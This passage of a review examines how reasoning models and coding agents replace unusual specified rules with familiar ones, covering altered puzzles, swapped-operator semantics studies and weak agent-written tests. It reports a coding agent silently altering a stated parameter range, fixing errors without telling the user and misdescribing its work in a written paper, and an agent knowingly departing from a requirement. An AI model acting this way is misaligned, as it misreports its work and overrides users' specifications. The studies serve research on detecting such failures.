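| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 23.3 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 73.3 | 52.8 |

Scores dropped in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the drop varied a lot. The Qwen models lost 14 to 31 points, while Gemini's puzzle score barely changed. Claude lost 20 points on the puzzles, but its losses on math were well within the margin of error.

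Jang and colleagues also compared separately trained models, such as DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. Those pairs are harder to interpret because the models differ in more than how long they reason. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives an example from another area, a conversational trait it calls "warm restraint". Reasoning seemed to harm this trait when separately trained models were compared, but none of the 11 models whose reasoning could be switched on and off got significantly worse with it on.

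The paper's main measure isn't plain accuracy. It counts only responses that seem to take in the problem's conditions:

p-pass@1 = correct responses that take in the conditions / all responses that take in the conditions.

GPT-4o-mini decided which responses qualified for the filtered measure by checking whether their first 15 paragraphs resembled any step of the correct solution. This is a rough test of understanding, and applying it can change which model scores higher. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, solved 38% of the altered puzzles, compared with 30% for the standard model it was paired with, but scored slightly lower on the filtered measure, 39% against 41%.

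### Faulty answers in the math problems

Three of the six sample math problems in the paper have a faulty answer:

- One problem asks for every real *x* other than 1 for which (*x*² + 2*x* + 1) / (*x*² − 1) = 2. The official answers are 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is correct.
- Another assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters *a* to *i*, with the first six letters taking consecutive numbers, and asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*) / *ghi*. The official answer is 1/36. But (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84, which is smaller.
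- The last asks for the least possible *a* + *b*, where *b* can be any number above 1. There is no least value, since *b* can always be closer to 1.

Faults like these could produce part of the drop. A model that reasons at length may check −1, reject it and lose the mark, while a quicker solution makes the same mistake as the official answer and gets the mark. Six problems are too few to estimate how common such faults are, but the math results deserve little weight until someone rechecks the answers.

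The puzzle results are more convincing because the sample puzzles have obvious answers and three of the four models lost at least 20 points. However, all 80 questions use only ten ideas.

### Three ways to lose a condition

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the faulty reasoning. In *interpretation overload*, the model rejects the plain reading of a condition and tries others. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as "temporarily infertile" and returned to the Fibonacci sequence, which solves the famous version.

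In *input distrust*, the model treats the request as containing a typo, mistranslation or other error. One request included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

In *partial instruction attention*, the model uses only some of the conditions, usually the later or more prominent ones. In a likely example, an altered AIME problem defines *z* as a "positive real number", but the model treated it as a complex number with modulus 4.

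The Tower of Hanoi error is an unusually clear case of a model detecting a mismatch but still giving the template answer, because it had to process the statement to dismiss it as a typo. The example about *z* is less clear, because the model may never have detected the condition.

Jang and colleagues measured how much of the reasoning follows the familiar solution. They converted each paragraph of reasoning into an embedding and calculated a *contamination ratio*, the share of paragraphs more similar to the original problem's solution than to the altered one's. Accuracy hardly changed up to a ratio of about 40%, then dropped sharply. In wrong answers from reasoning models, the ratio tended to rise as the reasoning went on. This rise is consistent with an early mistake shaping the later steps, but any long solution to the wrong problem would look much the same, whatever started it.

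### Cutting the reasoning short

If long reasoning causes the errors, stopping it early should help. Jang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B. When its reasoning reached a fixed token limit, they added a sentence that made the model answer immediately.

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Altered AIME (%) | Original AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added limit | 29.6 | 72.8 |
| 10,000 | 36.0 | 57.4 |
| 6,000 | 39.7 | 50.0 |
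| 2,000 | 51.5 | 28.7 |

The shortest limit gave the best score on the altered problems and the worst on the originals. The trade-off was weaker on MATH500. A short limit is a poor general fix because whoever sets it doesn't know which kind of problem will come next. Hints that the problem contained no typos and that the model should follow the instructions raised the score on the altered AIME problems to between 36% and 43% and barely changed the score on the originals.

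OpenAI's o4-mini showed the opposite pattern. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high improved its score on altered MATH500 problems from 26.5% to 38.5%. On altered AIME problems, it scored 19.1% at low effort, 25.0% at medium and 22.8% at high. Its scores in the paper's main math comparison are identical to its low-effort scores. At high effort, it would have matched or slightly beaten the two GPT-4o versions in that comparison on MATH500.

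### Harmless variation and crucial details

Errors on altered problems can also come from general instability. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) introduced a test based on one simple question: if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, the journal version of the study, that accuracy fluctuated strongly when only the numbers changed. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini did clearly better than conventional ones, but their accuracy still fluctuated. Control questions of a similar form ruled out basic trouble with reading the text or the numbers.

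A model that succeeds with six sisters and fails with four is inconsistent, which is a different failure from missing a crucial detail, because changing the numbers changes the answer but not the method. A near-miss version would ask how many sisters Alice's *sister* has. If Alice has six sisters, the answer is six, and a model that answers seven has probably applied the usual rule to the wrong person. A test could use both kinds of change. If a model answers *M* + 1 to the sister question far more often than it gets the number variations wrong, inconsistency alone can't explain the result.

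Golikov and colleagues tested a purer form of harmless variation, changing how the text of AIME 2024 problems was written but not the problems themselves. They reversed the text, wrote it around a rectangle or scrambled it in other ways, and each prompt explained how to recover the original. The leading commercial models performed well, but open-weight reasoning models lost up to 55% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the models that performed well. It scored low on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles, but it answered those without thinking mode.

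### The car-wash question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined the car-wash question with matched pairs. The question resembles a near miss because walking makes sense for most errands that close to home, and one detail, washing the car, changes the answer. Unlike in an altered puzzle, the model has to infer the decisive condition, which is that the car must be at the car wash.

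The CORE-100 test has 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, changes which option is sensible. Ten models, in the versions available in July 2026, answered both choices in each pair seven times at their default reasoning settings. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Applied the condition when it held (%) | Applied it when it didn't (%) |
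|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 |

The human figures look somewhat better than they should, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to include. All ten models raised false alarms more often than they missed conditions, but they still missed many conditions of the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. On those questions, GPT-5.4 chose the right option in only 47% of its answers.

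Li and colleagues also told four models to think step by step. The gap between the two columns changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Some of these models already reason by default, so this doesn't show what would happen with reasoning switched off. But the result casts doubt on Jo's 85%, because Jo's experiment had no version in which walking was correct and so couldn't reveal false alarms.

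A model can write down the decisive fact and still fail to act on it. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that hide an impossibility among numbers, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly rejected 54.8% of them and GPT-5.5 rejected 45.5%. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong reasoning model had failed. The published error rates add up only if the "hard fail" category includes responses that mention the problem late. If so, both models mentioned the impossibility in more than half of their failures. A model could make the same error after writing down an altered detail, although impossible requests aren't near misses.

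### Models from 2026

In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of 255 human-written puzzles with hints, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. But the benchmark has no altered versions of these puzzles, and the riddle results suggest that a high score on originals is poor evidence of how well a model handles near misses.

The direct comparisons with reasoning on and off are informal. Christopher Horrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026), asked the car-wash question through consumer chat interfaces, usually once per setting. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 recommended walking, the wrong answer, with thinking off and driving with it on, while GPT-5.4 recommended walking both times. Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in all three of its modes. In an April run, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to walking. By May, after an update,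 it answered correctly, but the question was famous by then, so some models may have learned the answer in training.

More systematic tests of other tasks give mixed results. On questions about the letters in a text, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 89.9% to 81.9% when the prompt included one example, while Gemma4-31B did about as well with or without thinking. *IndustryCode* (2026) tested Doubao-1.6, a ByteDance model, on industrial programming tasks. With thinking on, reasoning failures fell from 11.8% to 0.8%, but misinterpretations of the problem rose from 15.0% to 30.4%. If altered puzzles work the same way, longer reasoning would make a model better at solving the problem as it interprets it, but no more likely to interpret it correctly.

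*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studies how thinking changes the way models read "some" and "or" by varying the number of thinking tokens while keeping the model and prompt template fixed. Applying the same method to familiar puzzles, near misses and harmless rewordings would show whether longer reasoning reduces missed differences and how many false alarms it adds.

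## How coding assistants replace a nonstandard rule with the common one

When a specification contains an unusual rule, a coding assistant may implement the common rule instead without telling the user. This is *silent normalization*, and the resulting code is a template answer. The most controlled evidence comes from tests in which the symbol + means subtraction. In one version, the reasoning model QwQ 32B correctly predicted the results of 98% of short programs when the symbols had their usual meanings, but only 7% when the meanings were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% and 98%. These tests measure how well models predict the results of programs rather than how they write code, so they can't show how often assistants replace a rule in everyday work.

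### Four places to lose the rule

Suppose a historian asks for a function that identifies leap years in the Julian calendar, and the specification states that every year divisible by four is a leap year. The familiar template is the modern rule, which excludes century years unless they are divisible by 400. The altered detail is the missing exception. An assistant could lose it at any of four stages:

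1. **Reading the specification.** The assistant summarizes the request as "write a leap-year function" and works from the summary.
2. **Planning.** It notes the historian's rule but plans to call Python's ready-made `calendar.isleap`, which applies the modern one. Or it takes the missing exception for an oversight and adds it.
3. **Writing the code.** The plan is right, but after `year % 4 == 0` the assistant adds the century exception that usually follows.
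4. **Writing the tests.** It tests 2023 and 2024, for which both rules give the same answer, or it tests 1900 and expects the modern answer.

The two rules disagree on only three years in every 400, so a test of ten randomly chosen years would miss the mistake about 93% of the time. A wrong test can do more harm than a weak one like this. If it asserts that 1900 is not a leap year, correct code will fail, and an assistant that revises its code until the tests pass will remove the historian's rule. A test that correctly distinguishes the rules would also use 1900, but would take the expected answer from the specification.

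### Swapped names and lists that start at one

The language models tested in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) failed almost completely when a single line changed what familiar names meant. The researchers took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and put a line such as `len, print = print, len` before each one. After that line, `print` measures length and `len` prints, so the code to print the length of `x` is `len(print(x))`. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the original function body and the corrected one.

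Every model tested this way rated the wrong version as more probable every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models tended to prefer it more strongly. Chat models saw both versions and had to choose the correct one. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the chat models favored the familiar version rather than simply being unable to tell which was right.

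*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. If `letters` contains a, b and c, then `letters[1]` is b in Python but a in ThonPy. Models had to predict the output of ThonPy programs or write new ones. Counting from 1 isn't inherently harder, and languages such as MATLAB and R do it.

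A model could fail this test because it didn't understand the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check with much simpler cases, such as looking up one item in a list. If a model passes the check but fails on full programs, it understood the rule but stopped following it. The study had 11 tasks, including addition in base 9 and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and the three other models did substantially worse under the changed rules, though still better than chance on most tasks.

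These models are long out of date. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on questions that included code execution with changed conditions. GPT-5 scored 63 to 69 out of 100 for identifying the variables in the code-execution questions, but those scores don't measure how well it would run the code.

### What KeywordSwap and KeywordObf separate

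Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models the complete rules of a small language that resembles C. Each prompt contained the language's grammar, formal rules for its operations and a program to run. The researchers changed the language in two ways:

- **KeywordSwap** exchanges the meanings of familiar operators. Plus becomes minus, multiplication becomes division, "less than" becomes "greater than", "equal" becomes "not equal" and "and" becomes "or", and the reverse.
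- **KeywordObf** keeps the standard meanings but replaces every operator and keyword with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen.

Under KeywordSwap, `7 + 2` equals 5, but a model that applies the usual meaning of `+` will answer 9. Under KeywordObf, the sum is still 9, but a letter stands for the operator, and the model has to look up its meaning. Both versions require the model to use the supplied rules, but KeywordSwap is closer to a near miss because only it uses a familiar symbol whose usual meaning leads to a wrong answer.

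KeywordObf also replaces all 20 operators and keywords that the researchers list, while KeywordSwap affects only 12. If models just had trouble with unfamiliar rules, KeywordObf should be at least as hard as KeywordSwap. A lower score on KeywordSwap therefore suggests that the familiar meanings interfere.

The rules came in two notations. *Small-step semantics* has a rule for each tiny step, such as working out the left side of a sum before the right. The *K framework* has fewer, broader rules. The table gives the percentage of 162 short, human-written programs for which a model got every variable's final value right.

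| Model | K, usual meanings | K, KeywordSwap | K, KeywordObf | Small-step, usual meanings | Small-step, KeywordSwap | Small-step, KeywordObf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answer only | 29 | 4 | 12 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
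| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The full study covers 11 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Scores were lower with KeywordSwap than with KeywordObf in 29 of the 30 comparisons, the exception being Gemini 2.5 Pro with the K rules. Step-by-step reasoning helped Llama a great deal with the usual meanings and with unknown symbols, but not at all with swapped operators. Results for the models trained to reason at length ranged from near-total failure to almost no loss.

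QwQ 32B's results also depended heavily on notation. On the same programs with the same swap, it scored 71% with the K rules and 7% with the small-step rules. The model can therefore override the usual meaning of + in at least some cases, though the study doesn't explain why the notation mattered so much.

Most models could read the changed rules. In a separate check, they had to match formal rules to English descriptions, with five options each time, and most scored close to 100% even under KeywordSwap. This suggests that many of them can recognize that a rule makes + subtract, yet still add when they run the program. However, recognizing one rule at a time is easier than keeping track of all 78 rules in the small-step version.

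Thimmaiah and colleagues also checked whether KeywordObf is hard only because models split rare letters into several tokens. When they replaced the letters with symbols that GPT-4o-mini reads as single tokens, its score with the small-step rules fell from 8.4% to 7.0%, so splitting doesn't explain that model's failures. Variation between runs is too small to explain the main results, since the standard deviation was usually below 2 points and never above 5.2.

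The scores count every wrong final value the same way, whether the model used an operator's usual meaning or made an arithmetic slip. The contrast with KeywordObf strongly suggests that the usual meanings caused errors, but it doesn't show what share of the errors were template answers.

### Choosing a rule and applying it

A second task asked models to list, in order, the rules that apply to a single statement. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that most models fail under KeywordSwap on this task too, though the results are less dramatic. With the K rules, KeywordSwap lowered scores more than KeywordObf did in only 5 of 15 comparisons. In one of those five, o3-mini fell from 93% to 65% under KeywordSwap and to 84% under KeywordObf. Under the small-step rules, GPT-5-mini scored 80% with the usual meanings and 81% with the swapped ones.

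The tasks may differ because a model can often choose the right rule for `x + y` by looking for the plus sign, and has to subtract only when it works out the result. If so, the habit of using the common rule causes most of its errors when the model applies the unusual one. Quoting the unusual rule correctly in a plan would then be weak evidence that a coding assistant's code will follow it.

In a third task, models had to write out every step of a program's execution, with the rule and the variable values at each one. Only four models got any of these traces completely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting 25% right under the K rules in all three versions and 32% to 35% under the small-step rules. Swapping the operators made little difference to its scores, so most of its errors must have had another cause, such as losing track over many steps.

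The swap's effect on Gemini did show up in longer programs. The researchers also tested programs that a language model had translated from C++ (median 106 lines) and automatically generated programs (median 794 lines). The table gives Gemini's scores for final values.

| Programs | Rules | Usual meanings (%) | KeywordSwap (%) | KeywordObf (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | K | 94 | 85 | 91 |
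| Translated | Small-step | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Generated | K | 69 | 26 | 49 |
| Generated | Small-step | 69 | 39 | 47 |

The median number of steps was similar in the two sets, at 180 for translated programs and 190 for generated ones, so it doesn't explain the difference in results. The generated programs have far more text and much deeper nesting. The scoring is also strict, since a single wrong variable fails the whole program. With swapped operators and small-step rules, Gemini got 39% of the generated programs entirely right but 71% of the individual variables. A short demonstration that a model can follow an unusual rule may therefore be weak evidence that it will follow the rule throughout a large file.

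### A follow-up with the opposite order

Running a program step by step is demanding, so some of these failures might come from the length of the task. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, published in October, asked for much less. A model had to decide whether a program would run or break a rule, and name the rule if it broke one. The team took 491 valid programs from the earlier study and made five invalid versions of each:

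- a `break` command outside a loop
- a `continue` command outside a loop
- a division by zero
- a remainder after division by zero
- a variable used before its declaration

All the models had openly available weights. The table gives accuracy on the human-written programs, where guessing scores 16% to 18%.

| Model | K, usual meanings | K, KeywordSwap | K, KeywordObf | Small-step, usual meanings | Small-step, KeywordSwap | Small-step, KeywordObf |
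|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 | 79 | 91 | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99 | 81 | 72 | 97 | 78 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, answer only | 70 | 57 | 39 | 92 | 71 | 45 |

Across all models, the median drop was 19 points under KeywordSwap and 32 points under KeywordObf, the reverse of the earlier order. The first two models in the table lost more under KeywordSwap in both notations, although Marinov and colleagues describe KeywordObf as consistently harder on these programs.

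The choice of errors probably explains much of the reversal. Of the five, only division by zero depends on an operator whose meaning KeywordSwap changes. A misplaced `break` looks the same as before, so a model can recognize it without overriding any habit. Each error makes up a sixth of the data, so a model that failed on every division by zero would lose about 17 points, close to the median drop. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on this error fell under KeywordSwap. KeywordObf hides `break` and `continue` behind new symbols, and accuracy fell most on those two errors. The two studies are therefore compatible, since the familiar meaning may mislead models just as much in the follow-up but applies to fewer of the questions.

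The most common mistake was to approve an invalid program. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B did this 549 times across all versions of the human-written set, or for about 11% of the invalid programs. If an assistant reviews its own code in the same way, it will sometimes approve code that breaks a rule in its prompt. Some of the other errors are less serious than they look from the scores. In one case, the same model correctly explained that a program took a remainder after division by zero, but its answer was marked wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

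### Two agents with the same specification

Coding agents write and run whole programs, so they also have to decide what to do when a specification looks wrong. Inguglia (*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex nearly identical instructions for a seven-step analysis. The agents had to add 100 simulated black hole merger signals to simulated detector noise, search for them and write a paper on the results.

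The instructions for the first run contained three mistakes. They used a command option that the installed software didn't have, numbered the signal files from 1 to 100 instead of 0 to 99, and led to a data file whose header the next program couldn't read. Claude Code fixed all three without reporting them. Codex reported each one, corrected its script and restarted that step. Claude Code finished in 3.4 minutes and Codex in 15.9, and both found all 100 signals.

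The instructions couldn't work as written, so these fixes aren't silent normalization. But Claude Code's user would still have a faulty specification and wouldn't have been told. If the agent reports the corrections it thinks are necessary, the user also has a chance to catch any that aren't.

In the second run, Claude Code unnecessarily changed the range of signal strengths. The signals in the first run had been unrealistically strong, so the instructions now specified signal-to-noise ratios between 7 and 50. A signal counted as detected only above 8, so the range deliberately included a few signals that the search might miss. Codex used the stated range and detected 99 of 100 signals, missing one at 7.97. Claude Code raised the lower bound to 8 without saying so and detected all 100. The results table lists its range as 8 to 48, so the upper bound may have changed too, although Inguglia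 discusses only the lower one.

Inguglia suggests that Claude Code treated the 7 as a human error, and describes the instruction as ambiguous. The instruction stated the lower bound clearly but left open whether the user had noticed that this bound was below the detection threshold, which would have been a good reason to ask. If Claude Code did take the 7 for an error, it lost the rule while interpreting or planning, not while writing the code.

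The change was hard to see in the output. If signal strengths are spread evenly from 7 to 50, only two or three in 100 fall between 7 and 8. The average recovered strength was 27.9 for Claude Code and 29.0 for Codex, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Both agents also met the original success criterion of detecting more than 80% of signals, and the result of the altered analysis looked better.

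The paper an agent writes about its work may not reveal a change either, and may mislead readers about what the agent did. In its paper on the first run, Claude Code gave the signals' masses as 40 to 100 and 20 to 60 times that of the Sun. Those are the ranges for the search templates, while the signals had masses of 50 to 80 and 20 to 50. Claude Code also wrote that the distances were chosen to make every signal detectable, but the files came with randomly drawn distances.

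This is a very small sample of one simple analysis and two runs. Even if both agents had the same 50% chance of moving the bound, exactly one of them would move it in half of such comparisons. Inguglia also reconstructed the behaviour from logs and the agents' own reports, and each agent ran on its own company's models. The case shows that silent normalization can happen in practice, but not that Claude Code does it more often than Codex.

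### Repositories and old library interfaces

In a large software project, the nonstandard rule is often a version number. A user might ask for code that follows version 2 of a library when most of the model's training examples used version 1. The requested version is then the detail that differs from the familiar template, which uses the older interface.

Some of these substitutions are easy to notice. The data library pandas removed `DataFrame.append` in version 2.0, so code that calls it in that version stops with an error. Others go unnoticed. Pydantic, a library that checks data formats, replaced `.dict()` with `.model_dump()` in version 2 but kept the old method working with a warning. If an assistant writes `.dict()`, the code will usually pass its tests, even though it doesn't use the interface the user asked for.

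None of the experiments above measures how often either kind of substitution happens, or how common silent normalization is in repository work generally. A useful test would give assistants requests whose stated rule differs from the common one, then record whether the code follows the stated rule and whether the assistant mentions any departure from it. An assistant that uses the common rule and explains why has still departed from the specification, but the user can correct it. Accuracy scores such as those for KeywordSwap can't separate disclosed departures from silent ones, because the models had no opportunity to report a change.

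## Finding the replaced rule in generated code

A test can reveal a replaced rule only if its input gives different outputs under the stated rule and the common one. Anyone who knows both rules can easily write such a *discriminating test*, but models often write test suites without one. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) had three models write 600 suites for requirements with two possible readings, and 42.7% of the suites had no test that distinguished the readings. Another approach requires a coding agent to report, before it writes any code, which requirements it plans to depart from. This raised one agent's success rate from 44% to 50%, but it doesn't cover details the agent missed.

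### A rounding rule that 100 random tests usually miss

Suppose a specification says to round amounts to whole dollars, with halves going up, and an assistant writes Python's `round(amount)`. That function rounds halves to the nearest even number. This is the common rule in computing, and according to *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (2025), the IEEE 754 standard for computer arithmetic makes it the mandatory default. The two rules disagree only on some of the halves:

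| Amount | Halves up | Halves to even |
|---|---|---|
| 2.49 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.50 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.51 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.50 | 4 | 4 |

Among non-negative amounts with two decimals, one in 100 ends in .50, and half of those have an even whole part, so one amount in 200 tells the rules apart. The chance that *n* random tests all miss the fault is

(1 − 1/200)ⁿ = 0.995ⁿ.

The chance that 100 random tests all miss the fault is about 61%, and it takes 598 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Testing the input 2.50 always exposes the fault. Although the fault is rare, it would make the total of 10,000 random amounts about $50 too low.

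Not every half distinguishes the two rules, since both round 3.50 to 4. As in the leap-year example, the expected value has to come from the specification, because `round(2.50)` or the code's own output would give 2. Rounding to cents needs extra care because computers can't store most decimal fractions exactly. Python stores 1.005 as slightly less than 1.005, so both rules give 1.00. It stores 0.125 exactly, so rounding half up gives 0.13 and rounding half to even gives 0.12.

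A program can search for an input on which the two rules give different results by running both, written as short functions, on the same values. Counting up from 0.00 in cents, it finds the first difference at 0.50. In *LoLBench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to strengthen the tests for large software projects. They altered a required value, condition or boundary, built a deliberately wrong solution from the altered requirement, and kept a new test only if that solution failed it. For a replaced rule, the obvious wrong solution to build is one that follows the common rule.

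Comparing several programs by the same model is a less reliable way to find such inputs, because models often repeat the same wrong reading. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), Richter and Papadakis found this on more than 10% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and on 32% of those in LiveCodeBench, a harder set. If the programs all round halves to even, they will agree on 2.50.

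### Tests that agents write themselves

In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for a full test suite for each. To evaluate the suites, they built an average of 74 faulty versions of each application, each breaking one stated requirement. The agents also wrote the applications, which the researchers checked with separate reference tests.

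| Model | Faulty versions caught (%) | Tests that accept correct code (%) | Reference tests its own code passes (%) | Cost per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5 | 96.1 | 91.8 | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9 | 88.2 | 86.2 | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7 | 94.4 | 86.9 | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6 | 78.1 | 66.8 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3 | 74.1 | 65.4 | $0.03 |

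Most of the tests were correct but too weak. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the faulty version ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one path, so the correct and faulty versions both passed. Because the researchers designed the faults so that few tests would catch them, these percentages don't estimate how many ordinary bugs get through.

Tests can also use the right input but expect the wrong output. In *TestPrism* (2026), two experts examined 286 failed attempts at writing tests. Half failed because of a faulty check, and about a third because they didn't cover the relevant behavior.

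A model is more likely to write tests with wrong expected values when it has already written faulty code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared tests that models wrote from the task description alone with tests they wrote after producing a faulty program. The tests written from the description caught 25% of the faulty programs, while those written after the code caught 14%. In many cases, the tests written from the description triggered the faulty behavior less often, so their advantage probably came from better expected values. With one prompting method that included the code, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests but still caught fewer faults.

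Hiding the code from the model while it writes the tests doesn't help if it misreads the specification the same way both times. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which the code and its tests agree but are both wrong.

Working through the specification rule by rule makes it harder to leave a requirement untested. In an experiment by Haeri and Ghelichi (*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, 2026), models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some of the rules. Another model then wrote tests for the 30 functions that turned out to be faulty:

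| What the test writer received | Faulty functions caught |
|---|---|
| The short request | 0 of 30 |
| The short request and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| All the rules, as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| All the rules, as a list, with one test for each | 30 of 30 |

The test writer that received the rules had information that the programmer lacked, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit for replaced rules. An assistant that misread "round halves up" in the specification may misread it again in a list.

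Even when every rule has a test, the tests may not distinguish correct code from faulty code. In a later task, a size had to be at least 1. The test used 0, for which the code already raised an error, so it missed the fault at −1. This is the same mistake as testing the rounding rule with 3.50.

Tests written without access to the rules can introduce the common behavior into the code. One specification said to leave out zero units when formatting a duration, so an hour should appear as "1h". The test writer wasn't given this rule, so its test expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step changed the code to match.

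Tests written without the rules can also reject correct code. On three trickier tasks, they did so in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. In larger projects, even a full specification may not prevent this. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four recent models wrote test suites from the specification, and these suites accepted the correct human-written program only 30% to 56% of the time.

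### Departures the agent has considered

An agent may also depart from a rule knowingly. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied cases in which an agent thinks of a correct implementation and then chooses an incorrect one. They call this *specification satisficing*, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough. It has three conditions:

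1. The agent considers an implementation that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
2. It commits to another implementation it has considered, which doesn't meet the requirement.
3. It accepts that choice, for a reason that doesn't follow from the description.

Wang and Zhang distinguish four types of reason. The rounding examples below are invented.

| Type | The agent's reason | Possible excuse for rounding halves to even |
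|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else | "Halves up" just means normal rounding |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases it covers won't arise | No amount will end in exactly .50 |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | A few amounts can be a dollar off |
| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement | The totals are also supposed to be unbiased |

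One real case involved cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. If some fields failed to convert, a new method, `refine`, had to repair them with new data while preserving the fields that had converted correctly. DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. It then decided to merge all the new data, which could overwrite good fields, and described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

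By definition, these agents had considered the right choice. An assistant that reads "round halves up" as ordinary rounding, without thinking of the alternative, is not satisficing and knows of no departure to report. The study therefore doesn't cover details that an agent never noticed.

### SATISFIX

Ordinary self-review works poorly here because the agent has already accepted its reason and can accept it again. Wang and Zhang's method, SATISFIX, instead interrupts the agent just before it starts to write code:

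1. **Elicitation.** A message that claims to come from the task's maintainers says they may revise the task description. It asks where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it chose and why. The agent answers as an advisor and doesn't have to call anything a mistake.
2. **Reconsideration.** The agent learns that the first message didn't come from the maintainers and that the task hasn't changed. It lists the alternatives to each reported choice and plans how to check them against the description. A second message then tells it to carry out the plan, settle each choice and finish the task.

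In the cattrs case, the agent reported that merging violated a strict reading of the requirement. It then returned to its first idea, and the new code passed all 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang compared SATISFIX with three self-correction methods on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Self-Refine makes the agent criticize and revise its work over several rounds. DeCRIM splits the task into requirements and checks the work against each one. ProgCo makes the agent write and run a program that verifies its work. Wang and Zhang averaged the results over four runs with GPT-5.6-Luna.

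| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task | Input tokens per task (millions) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 44.25 | 49.0 | 3.37 | $0.64 |
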